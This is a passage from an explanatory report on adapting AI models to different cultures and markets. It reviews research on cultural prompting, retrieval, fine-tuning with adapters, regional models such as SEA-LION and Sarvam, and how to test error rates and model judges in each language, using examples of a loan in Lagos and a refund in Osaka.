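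A company could use this method to estimate how people in a market would react to a new refund rule, if it has survey data from that market. Abels and colleagues claim accuracy only for populations, so the company couldn't rely on the method to guess what one customer thinks.

### A test that models failed

Khan and colleagues came to a much more negative conclusion. They told the five models from their test of question formats to answer the same 180 questions as if they were people from each of 15 countries. They divided the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers by the average distance between the answers of people from different countries. The ratio was 6.14 with an instruction adapted from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt tuned by DSPy. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, people's answers were closer to those of people from other countries than to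 those of the models imitating them.

The ratio of 6.14 is hard to believe. The countries' averages had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so two countries would typically be about 0.16 apart on a question. Six times that is nearly the whole scale, so the models would have had to choose the opposite extreme from real people on almost every question. The way the researchers coded or compared the answers may have inflated the ratio. The ratio of 1.94 is plausible because it implies a distance of about 0.31, or roughly one option on a four-point scale.

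Even a ratio of 1.94 is compatible with the positive results, because the studies used different standards. Tao and colleagues tested whether naming a country brings a model closer to that country than it was before, while Khan and colleagues tested whether it brings the model closer than the people of another country are. GPT-4o could meet the first standard but not the second, since its average distance fell by a third but was still 1.57.

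The measures differ too. The map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so errors on separate questions can cancel out, whereas Khan and colleagues counted the error on each of the 180 questions. National averages also lie close together because averaging smooths out disagreement, while a model choosing one of four options can only move in steps of a third of the scale. Cultural prompting usually brings a model's answers closer to those of the country named, but a company that wants to know what Jordanians think should still survey them.

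### Looking up local facts

When a prompt names a country but gives no facts about it, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) notes that facts about regions such as Latin America appear too rarely in training text for models to memorize them reliably. A company can instead look up facts for each case and give them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

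For the Osaka refund, the software would use the customer's message to search a collection of documents on Japanese sales. It would add the closest passages to the prompt, including the Civil Code's one-year rule on defects. If the law changes, the company can replace one document without changing the model. It can add new slang or last night's football result the same way.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outside information helps a model answer about 34,000 questions on everyday life in ten countries. On the Ethiopian questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.3% right by itself, 62.9% with the best version of a collection the researchers had assembled, and 74.2% with web search. Asked to pick Ethiopia's most popular sports team from a list, the model alone chose Real Madrid. With web search it chose "coffee",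 the correct answer, which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee.

The researchers' own collection often lacked the relevant fact, or the software found a passage about the right country but the wrong situation. With web search, Gemini guessed more often in a test that asked for a stranger's nationality on the basis of a stereotype, where the right response was to express uncertainty. Nine people from each of the ten countries rated model-written stories set there, and neither method made the stories seem more culturally informed. All the models in this study were small and are now old, so a current model may start with more of the relevant knowledge.

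The marketplace should select documents by where the sale or loan takes place. If it selected them by the customer's name or script, a buyer in Chicago named Zhang Wei might get an answer based on Chinese law, which would be a new form of origin bias.

### Cultural notes for moderators

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, used retrieval to help people moderate posts from a culture they didn't know. The posts were Korean comments on news articles and videos, translated into English, and the moderators were graduate students from Indonesia and Germany. The students often lacked the background to judge the posts without help. For example, they marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive, although Koreans widely condemn people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule.

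The system had GPT-4o pick out phrases that needed explaining, search the web and write a factual note without judging the post. Three students judged 12 posts, first without the notes and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%, and GPT-4o's rose from 67% to 92%.

The students' result is weaker than it sounds. Their accuracy of 22% probably means they often chose the third option, "I don't know", since guessing between "offensive" and "not offensive" would be right half the time. Seven of the 12 posts were offensive, so someone who marked every post as offensive would have scored 58%. The students had also seen the posts before.

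In a larger test on 171 posts, three copies of GPT-4o read the notes and voted. The system accepted their decision when they agreed and passed the other 28 posts to three students. It got 78% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without notes. Most of the gain came from the 143 posts that no person saw, where accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. But the three copies all gave the wrong answer on 31 of those posts, and the system could not catch these errors. On posts that mainly required factual knowledge, accuracy fell slightly, from 78% to 75%.

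In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) took their notes from the people the posts affected. Over a month, 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Indigenous Chakma minorities collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained why. Mod-Guide searches these explanations and gives them to GPT-4, which advises a writer on how a post might come across.

In one post, a member of the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army out of the hills that they didn't know how little they knew. GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in this without the explanations. When given them, it described the post as potentially condescending, and an expert on Indigenous issues judged that answer more accurate. GPT-4 missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in another post, both with and without the explanations.

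The evaluation leaves the main questions open. Das and colleagues tested the system on posts from the collection it searched, so it could have found the explanation for the very post it was judging. Contributors had found every post in the collection insensitive, so the test can't show how often the system would object to harmless posts. Only two experts checked accuracy, on ten posts, and 15 people judged which responses were most useful.

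### What each decision needs

The model needs facts to decide on the loan. An instruction to answer as an average Nigerian would add opinions about religion and authority, which should not affect a credit decision, and might introduce stereotypes about how Nigerians handle money. A note on how *esusu* payouts appear in a bank statement would help the model interpret the Lagos trader's file correctly. So would a news report that her market burned down in March, which would explain the drop in her sales.

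The refund decision also depends mostly on facts, such as the law, public holidays and the right form of address. But the model must decide what counts as "a fair exception", and the World Values Survey doesn't cover cases like a dented rice cooker. The company could give the model past decisions by experienced staff in Osaka as examples, after checking those decisions for the staff's own biases.

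To judge the Casablanca comment, the model needs information about what the words mean and how local readers would take them. Local readers' reactions are facts about their opinions, which the model can use without sharing those opinions. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest asking the model to predict, for example, how Moroccan football fans would understand the comment. The model can then apply the platform's own rule on threats. If the company tells the model to judge the comment as a Moroccan would, the model may apply its estimate of majority taste instead of the rule.

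A web search may find little about teasing in Moroccan Arabic or savings groups in one Lagos market, so local people would have to write some of the notes. Mod-Guide's 132 examples took a month's work and cover only two communities in one country.

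## Fine-tuning and regional models

A note about savings groups helps the Lagos trader only if the marketplace sends it with every loan file, and the model may still misapply it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changes the model itself. Fine-tuning on survey answers usually moves a model closer to a population's typical answers, but it also makes the model's answers more alike, and there is little evidence that it improves decisions. Some companies and institutes develop models for a whole region. These can be much better than a weak open model, but they have not beaten the best general models in published tests.

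### Choosing the training examples

Survey answers are the easiest local data to get. The World Values Survey is public, and a developer can turn each answer into a training example by pairing the question and a description of the respondent with the option that person chose. But the survey doesn't cover refunds or bank statements. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on the survey data alone could make a model's portrayals of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding short scenarios about local norms made the portrayals more distinct, though with some trade-offs.

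Local text is closer to what the model handles in use. To handle comments like the one from Casablanca, the company could pay Moroccan speakers to label a few thousand comments as threats or jokes. The content of the text may matter more than its language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes earlier work by Jinnai in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms written in English outperformed one trained on Western norms written in Japanese. If the marketplace trained its model on American support chats translated into Japanese, the model might learn American habits even if its Japanese was good.

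The company can also train the model on preferences by having staff in Osaka choose the better of two replies to the same late refund request. Their choices would add their own biases to the model, and these would be harder to remove from its parameters than from a prompt.

### Training on one answer or on all of them

Suppose the shop asks 100 people in Osaka what it should do about the dented rice cooker. Fifty choose a full refund, 30 a new lid and 20 a refusal. A developer could keep only the most common answer, or train on all of them. In each case training lowers a number called the loss:

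$$L_{\text{top}} = -\log p_1 \qquad L_{\text{all}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} h_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$, and $h_k$ is the share of people who chose it. The two losses favour different models:

| Model's probabilities | Loss on the most common answer | Loss on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 2.31 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.69 | 1.03 |

The first loss is lowest when the model always recommends a refund, and the second when its probabilities match the real split. Training on each of the 100 answers as a separate example has the same effect as using the second loss.

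A model trained on everyone's answers can still learn to give only the most common one. Suppose 50% of people favor a refund, 30% favor a second option, and 20% favor a third, and the model's reward is the share of people who agree with its answer. Matching this split gives an average reward of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38, while always recommending a refund gives 0.50. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained a small Qwen model with a reward of this kind. Its answers matched those of individual respondents more often, but their spread fell from 73% to 21% of the human spread.

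A model that has learned this split could recognize that people disagree about this case and pass it to an employee. The shop should not decide refunds by drawing at random from the split, just as a lender should not decide loans that way.

### One base model with many adapters

A company with thirty markets does not need thirty complete models. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

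$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they affect the model.

The trained pairs of matrices, one for each part of the model, together form an adapter. The marketplace could keep one base model in memory, load the Nigerian adapter for a loan in Lagos, and switch to the Japanese one for a refund in Osaka. If an adapter turns out to be harmful, the marketplace can remove it without affecting the other markets. This approach requires either a model with downloadable weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

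Developers have other ways to change a model without retraining all of it. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the developers of SeaLLM, a family of Southeast Asian models, made a separate version for each language by updating only the parameters they had linked to that language. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* describes a method that shifts a model's values without training, by changing its internal state while it runs.

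### Correcting the worst-served groups

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested whether a small adapter could correct a model for the groups it represented worst. They defined 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked three models to answer as a member of each group how important God is in their life, from 1 to 10. The groups came from China, the United States and Slovakia, which they used in place of Poland because the survey's latest wave has no Polish data.

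Their measure of misalignment is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one:

$$\hat W_1 = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_H(k) - F_M(k)\right|$$

$F_H(k)$ and $F_M(k)$ are the shares of human and model answers at $k$ or below, and 9 is the greatest possible distance. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 7, the score would be 3/9, or 0.33.

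| Model and origin | United States | Slovakia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.436 |

No model fitted its own country, or the country used as a stand-in for it, best. About half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, but Qwen's answers for them were mostly 7 or 8.

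The researchers then trained adapters for Bielik and Qwen on the five groups each model represented worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training examples were each group's most common answers to about 200 other questions, none about religion. With roughly a thousand examples per model, training took less than 15 minutes on one chip. The table shows the average change in misalignment, so negative numbers are improvements.

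| Groups tested | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |

Bielik's adapter brought its answers for the target groups closer to the human answers, from about 3.1 points away to about 2.6. The adapter seems to have pushed answers up the scale for everyone, which improved the match for religious Americans and Slovaks but worsened it for secular Chinese people. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, misalignment rose by 251%. The average change across all 58 groups outside the training set was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed that some groups' results got worse.

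Much of that damage comes from using one adapter for every country. If the marketplace loaded Bielik's adapter only for American cases, Chinese customers would still get the original model. Separate adapters would not have helped Qwen, though, which got worse for four of the five groups it was trained to represent. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen was too small or that its earlier training made it hard to change, but they cannot tell which. They also tested only one survey question, and with another, results might improve or worsen for different groups.

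### Closer to the average, with less variety

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured how fine-tuning affects differences between countries. They trained six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then tested them on 80 people per country. Each prompt gave a person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

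They scored the similarity of two answers much as Wightman and colleagues scored agreement, from 1 for identical answers to 0 for answers at opposite ends of the scale. For questions whose answers have no order, the score is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average difference (1 minus the similarity) between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both run from 0 to 100 in the results.

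Fine-tuning raised alignment for all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity scores, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11, while real people scored 37.9. On average, the fine-tuned models used fewer than two different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people.

The fine-tuned models did not always give the most common answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the models answered "not very much" for every respondent. Zhang and colleagues see this as a cautious middle position that is close to many people's answers, but by their similarity score, "somewhat" would have been closer on average.

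Part of the narrowing may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the choices are, to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. Under that setting, even a model that had learned the rice cooker split perfectly would recommend a refund every time. The alignment gains should also be treated with caution, because the researchers trained and tested on the same 31 questions, though with different people.

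Ziaei's study addresses both problems. It trained models on answers to 15 World Values Survey questions from people in twelve countries, then tested them on six other questions. The best result came from Tulu 3 70B, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Training on people's choices raised the share of individual answers it predicted correctly from 49.7% to 57.9%, but its answers then had only half the spread of people's answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the spread from 50% to 51% of the human level, so the low temperature did not explain the narrow spread in this model.

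The loss varied widely by country, with the fine-tuned Tulu keeping 70% to 87% of the spread in the five WEIRD countries but 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Most of this gap existed before any survey training. It was absent from the base Llama model and appeared when Tulu's developers trained that model to follow instructions.

Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives a single answer for each description, because two people with the same age, religion and country can disagree. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guess from these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread in people's answers on average. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below even that. Sending 5% of the questions to a different model raised Nigeria's figure from 13% to 36% on a separate part of the data.

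A uniform answer can be appropriate. On whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, Tulu's output was "never justifiable" for all 1,544 people, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 out of 10. A company would want that standard in its own decisions, but the output does not accurately describe what Kenyans think.

A much simpler method, always giving each country's most common answer, would have predicted survey answers correctly 63.2% of the time, more often than any of the models. That figure is somewhat inflated because Ziaei took the most common answers from the test data, but a company that only needs to know what most people in a market think can look it up.

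### From survey answers to decisions

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether survey training changes decisions in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They used three small open models and ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity. For each value, they trained an adapter to rate statements about it as unimportant while keeping the ratings for the other nine values unchanged.

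The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just paid off debts and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. The researchers measured how far the models' verdict probabilities moved in the expected direction, compared with those of a copy trained on unchanged ratings.

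On average, the verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models, with scores of 5.1 for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3. Lowering the value placed on security had a large effect on Qwen3's verdicts, with a score of 60.7. Lowering conformity moved all three models' verdicts slightly in the wrong direction, even though their survey answers had changed as intended.

Survey training can therefore affect judgements about specific situations, but a developer can't assume it will. Huang and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between the values models state and the actions they choose. Nie and colleagues changed one abstract value at a time and did not try to match any country's values, so their results do not show that a model trained on Japanese survey answers would judge cases as Japanese people do.

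There is some more direct evidence for content moderation. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the developers of CultureLLM, an earlier system, trained models on examples generated from World Values Survey questions, which improved the models' detection of offensive language in the cultures concerned. No published study appears to have tested whether survey training improves loan or refund decisions. For those decisions, training on loan files and refund requests that local staff have checked is a better option for the marketplace.

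### How regional models compare with general ones

A developer can build a regional model from scratch, as the Indian company Sarvam did with its 30B and 105B models, or continue training an open model on regional text. AI Singapore, a national research programme, used the second method to build its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia. PatagonIA specializes in Chilean Spanish.

Three studies compare these models with general ones. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses professional translators to put existing tests into 12 Southeast Asian languages. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3,471 questions on Indian history, law, culture and other subjects, written from textbooks and exam guides. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) introduces more than 23,000 multiple-choice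 questions made from Wikipedia articles about 20 Latin American countries.

| Test | Regional model | Comparable general model | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, eight low-resource Southeast Asian languages | SEA-LION v4 27B: 83.8% | Gemma 3 27B: 83.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 96.4% |
| Science, same languages | SEA-LION v4 27B: 71.5% | Gemma 3 27B: 71.5% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 86.1% |
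| Indian facts, in English | Sarvam 30B: 48.7% | Gemma 4 31B: 62.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 86.9% |
| Latin American culture, in Spanish | PatagonIA: 82.0% | GPT-4.1 mini: 81.5% | Mistral Large: 85.4% |

SEA-LION v4 27B is an adaptation of Google's Gemma. *OpenSeal* reports that SEA-LION's developers continued training a Gemma model on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages. Yet in the Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION scored within about one point of Gemma 3 27B on every measure Han and colleagues used. They call regional training a vital strategy, but their results give it little support. Most of them work at Google, whose model ranked first, though Claude Sonnet 5 was only one point behind it in mathematics. Their tests also came from English or Indonesian originals, so knowing more about life in Laos would not raise a model's score.

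The Indian questions do test local knowledge, and the regional model, Sarvam 30B, did worse on them. In Hindi, Gemma 4 31B answered 66.9% correctly and Sarvam about 39%. In Tamil, the figures were 56.9% and about 33%. Gemma scored higher in every Indian language tested. Another Google model graded the answers, but Gemma was also well ahead in English when the answers were scored by simple text matching. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead is less reliable because the researchers used it to write the questions.

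Sarvam's larger model does better than its smaller one. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a model judged the quality of answers in Indian languages and gave Sarvam 105B 3.34, Sarvam 30B 2.51 and Gemma 4 31B 3.96. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested whether models could turn questions into database queries. Sarvam 105B scored 7.0 points lower when the questions were in five Indian languages instead of English, about the same drop as GPT-5.6 Luna's 6.5. But Sarvam got only 20% right in English, so it lost about a third of its correct answers.

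A buyer would struggle to compare Indian models using their developers' own reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no test that all the main developers had adopted. Reporting differs even between models from the same developer. Sarvam reports a score on the MILU knowledge test for its 30B model but not for its 105B model.

In Latin America, the difference between the regional model PatagonIA and GPT-4.1 mini is small. Karmim and colleagues write that PatagonIA does not outperform GPT-4.1 mini, but their table puts it slightly ahead in both Spanish and Portuguese. Every model tested, including PatagonIA, did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America. The study did not include any of the strongest models of late 2026. Another regional model, Latam-GPT, is Llama 3.1 70B with further training on 300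 billion tokens, many of them from Latin American sources, but it had no score when the study appeared in March.

### Where adaptation made a large difference

The best result for a regional model comes from *SEA-LION-v4.8* (AI Singapore, 2026). AI Singapore adapted two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and tested them on SEA-HELM, a set of tasks in seven languages that native speakers helped to write or translate. The larger model's overall score rose from 49.3 to 63.4, its Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4, and its Burmese score from 5.0 to 31.4.

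AI Singapore first trained the models on question-and-answer data, reasoning, code and pairs of translated texts. It then had each model generate responses and trained it to match a much larger Nemotron model's predictions for each token. AI Singapore did not report results for a version trained the same way without the regional text, so some of the gain may come from the larger model rather than the regional data.

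These gains are much larger than those over Gemma, probably because the original Nemotron was very weak in Burmese and Tamil. In the Indian study that rated Gemma 4 31B at 3.96, Nemotron 3 Super scored 1.40. An institute that wants a good Tamil model might therefore gain as much by choosing a better base model as by training a weak one further.

### Cost, data and upkeep

The computing is cheap. Multiplying AI Singapore's figures for chips and hours gives about 4,500 chip-hours for the smaller model and 8,700 for the larger one. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, the computing would cost roughly $18,000 and $35,000, not counting staff, failed attempts or making the data.

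Good local data can cost as much as the computing. Han and colleagues paid translators $0.16 a word for the mathematics problems. At that price, translating 2,000 support messages of 50 words each would cost $16,000 per language, and the marketplace would still need native speakers to judge the answers. Some languages have little text to buy. AI Singapore had no dedicated Filipino text in the first stage of training, although scores in Filipino still rose a little.

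Training a model on one language can improve its performance in a related one, but it can also cause mistakes. The word *lawas* means "week" in Han and colleagues' test questions in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, but "body" in Cebuano, which has far more speakers. Some models read an Ilocano problem about weeks as one about health. A lender's model that made this mistake could misread a repayment schedule.

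An adapted model also keeps its base model's tokenizer unless the developer replaces it. SEA-LION v4.8 needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The extra tokens make the model slower and more expensive to run in those languages, and AI Singapore believes they also limit how much it can learn from additional text.

Further training can damage skills a model already had. The smaller SEA-LION v4.8 improved overall, but its score for following instructions in Indonesian fell from 88.1 to 80.3, and its knowledge score in Vietnamese fell from 63.3 to 55.5. Sailor2 20B, a Southeast Asian model built on the Qwen2.5 family, scored 77.6% on mathematics in the low-resource languages that Han and colleagues tested, compared with 36.2% for the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. But in science it scored 34.3%, compared with 49.2% for Qwen2.5 7B. A company that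 wanted one regional model for both loan arithmetic and product questions would need to test it on each task.

Upkeep may be the largest cost over time. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so when the marketplace moves to a new base model, it has to retrain and retest all thirty adapters. Regional developers have the same problem. AI Singapore has built successive versions of SEA-LION on models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, and had to repeat the work for each new base model.

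### Whether better general models make regional ones unnecessary

Current scores are a strong argument against regional models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored less than three points lower in mathematics in the low-resource Southeast Asian languages than in English, which leaves a regional model little to gain there. Earlier, *La Leaderboard* (2025) tested 50 open models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, and general models from Google, Meta and Alibaba scored highest.

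Many users may be unable to send their data to Google or Anthropic. A bank may have to keep customer files in the country, and a government may not want a foreign supplier to be able to change or withdraw the model it relies on. These users could run a regional model locally, but they could also download Gemma 4 and run that locally. A regional model therefore has to be better than Gemma 4, and Sarvam 30B is not better on Indian facts.

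Regional training is easier to justify for languages in which every open model a buyer can afford to run is weak. Burmese may be one, since even the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model scored only 31.4 in it after a sixfold improvement. A developer with customers worldwide has less reason to spend money on Burmese than an institute in Singapore does.

Published tests may also not cover the work regional models are built for. They consist largely of school problems, trivia and translated passages, and none of them measures whether a model can recognize an *esusu* payout in a bank statement or a joke in Moroccan Arabic. A regional model could be better or worse than a general one at such work without the scores showing it, so the marketplace would have to run both on its own cases to find out.

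Regional projects can be useful even if few people adopt their models. AI Singapore's SEA-HELM includes tasks that native speakers wrote for their own languages, and any developer can test a model on them. If Google used those tasks to find and fix Gemini's mistakes in Burmese, people in Myanmar would benefit even if nobody there used AI Singapore's own model, SEA-LION.

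## Testing, cutoffs and human review in each market

The marketplace can't know whether a better prompt, an adapter or a regional model has helped the Lagos trader until it tests each one on files like hers. A reliable test needs about a thousand labelled cases per market, which is practical in Spanish but hard in Yoruba. Using another model to label the cases is cheaper, but its labels are least reliable in the languages that most need checking. Separate cutoffs for each market and human reviewers can correct some of the errors a test finds, but reviewers often adopt a model's bias even when they know about it.

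### Which cases to test

The company can test for origin bias by copying old loan files and changing one detail in each copy, such as the name, its script, the language of the note or the country. It then counts how many approvals become refusals and vice versa. It should also run some unchanged files twice, because a model may not give the same answer each time. Random changes go both ways about equally often, so bias shows up as a surplus in one direction.

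Translated cases help measure the language gap because they keep the facts the same in every language. But an American complaint translated into Japanese won't show how the Osaka customer might hint at a dented lid. Native speakers should therefore also write cases in their own words from a fixed list of facts, such as a lid that arrived dented and a request on day sixteen. Where the instructions allow "a fair exception", the company should ask several people in Osaka what they consider fair and record how their answers split.

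Translations also need careful checking. In Global-MMLU, volunteers changed only 17.7% of the translated questions they worked on, less than half the share that professionals changed. Singh and colleagues think this was probably because the volunteers had less time, rather than because the translations were better. A rushed check leaves in translation mistakes that later look like the model's errors.

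The company should run all these tests before launch, and again whenever its supplier updates the model or someone edits the prompt. After launch it also needs to check a random sample of live cases regularly, because customers will write things that nobody thought to test.

### Errors by market and by type

A model can have high accuracy and still miss many of the cases it is meant to find, if those cases are rare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined what eight large platforms reported under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025. Facebook's automated moderation had an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of 0.52, so it missed 48% of violations. Most posts are harmless, so even a system that removed nothing would have high accuracy. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015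 for user content, though the recall is so low that it may be a reporting mistake.

The law requires these figures for each official EU language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country instead. A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, so it can't show which language has the problem.

The marketplace should likewise report wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately for each market and language. To find wrong refusals, local loan officers would have to judge a sample of refused files, or the company could approve a few of them at random and see who repays.

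### How many cases a market needs

Suppose the model makes errors in 5% of English cases, and the company wants to know if another market's rate is as high as 8%. The number of labelled cases it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting $z_\beta$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 8%. The result is 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03², or about 1,055 cases per group. Fifty markets would need about 53,000 cases. If two native speakers each spend five minutes on every case, the review takes about 176 hours for one market and about 8,800 hours for fifty.

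A market with 200 cases a month would need more than five months to supply 1,055. With 200 cases in each group, the company could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 13%, but not a rise from 5% to 8%. To compare wrong refusals, the company needs 1,055 applicants who should have received a loan, so it has to label even more files to find them.

Testing many markets also produces false alarms. If no market differed from English, 49 comparisons would still flag two or three. Making each test strict enough to prevent this would raise the number of cases needed to about 2,300 per market. Retesting only the flagged markets on new cases needs fewer cases in total.

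The company can reduce the total in several ways:

- **A larger English sample.** With 5,000 English cases, each of the other 49 markets needs about 700. The total falls to about 39,000, and the extra English labels are easy to buy.
- **Matched pairs.** Suppose that changing a name turns 4% of decisions into refusals and 1% into approvals. About 430 pairs would detect this, and nobody has to label them.
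- **Targeted sampling.** Suppose a tenth of cases are doubtful and have an error rate of 30%, while the rest have a rate of 2.2%. Spending a quarter of the labels on the doubtful tenth, then weighting the results back, gives the same precision with about a third fewer labels.

Pooling similar markets reduces the number of labelled cases needed, but it can hide a market with a high error rate. If nine Spanish-speaking markets have an error rate of 5% and a tenth has 15%, the pooled rate is only 6%. A company can compromise by moving each market's estimate part of the way towards the group's rate. If a market has 8 errors in 50 cases, or 16%, and the company gives the group's rate of 6% the weight of 100 cases, the estimate becomes (8 + 6) / 150, or 9.3%. This guards against overreacting to errors that are due to chance, but it also understates a real problem. It helps less with Yoruba than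 with Chilean Spanish, because no other market is an obvious match for Yoruba.

### Using another model as the judge

A company could avoid most of this labelling by having a second model mark the first model's answers. To test such a judge, researchers often give it the same case in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. They correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

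Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges each pass 95% of answers at random, they agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa is 0.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found an average kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages. On one mathematics task, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, hardly better than chance. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), an unmodified judge's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 on six datasets. Putting its verdicts in different languages to a vote raised accuracy by about a point on four of the datasets but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two.

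*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges in English and five other languages, mostly on advice in regulated fields such as finance and on automated decisions. In those cases, Cohere's Command A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected score was only 0.09 because it called nearly everything safe. The judges were usually more consistent on visible features, such as whether an answer included an explanation, and least reliable on cultural sensitivity. They also disagreed with each other, so a panel of models isn't a simple solution. The non-English versions came from Google Translate, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

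Judges may also be too generous in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research papers, cites a study in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. This could hide the fault the company is looking for. Suppose the true error rate is 8% in Yoruba and 5% in English. Suppose also that the judge catches half of the Yoruba errors and 90% of the English ones, and wrongly flags 1% of correct answers in both. The measured error rates would be 4.9% for Yoruba and 5.5% for English.

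The company can correct for this if people label enough Yoruba cases to measure the judge's own errors:

$$p = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

Here $o$ is the share of answers the judge flags, $s$ is the share of real errors it catches, and $f$ is the share of correct answers it wrongly flags. For Yoruba, the formula gives (0.049 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), which matches the true error rate of 8%. But 300 random cases would contain only about 24 errors, too few to measure $s$ well, so the human labellers need extra cases that probably contain errors.

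Researchers often skip this step. The same survey examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight reported no comparison with human or reference labels, including three on low-resource languages. Others made the comparison only in English. Most of the judges were models from 2025 or earlier. Current ones are probably better, but a company should still check its judge in Yoruba before relying on it in that language.

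### What separate cutoffs repair

If the model scores every Lagos file four points too low, the lender can correct the error by lowering the Lagos cutoff from 70 to 66. But suppose the model scores files with informal sales records eight points too low and scores the rest correctly. If half the files have informal records, the average error is still four points. With a cutoff of 66, the lender would refuse a trader with informal records who should score 72 but gets 64, and would approve a trader with bank statements who correctly scores 67, below the usual cutoff of 70.

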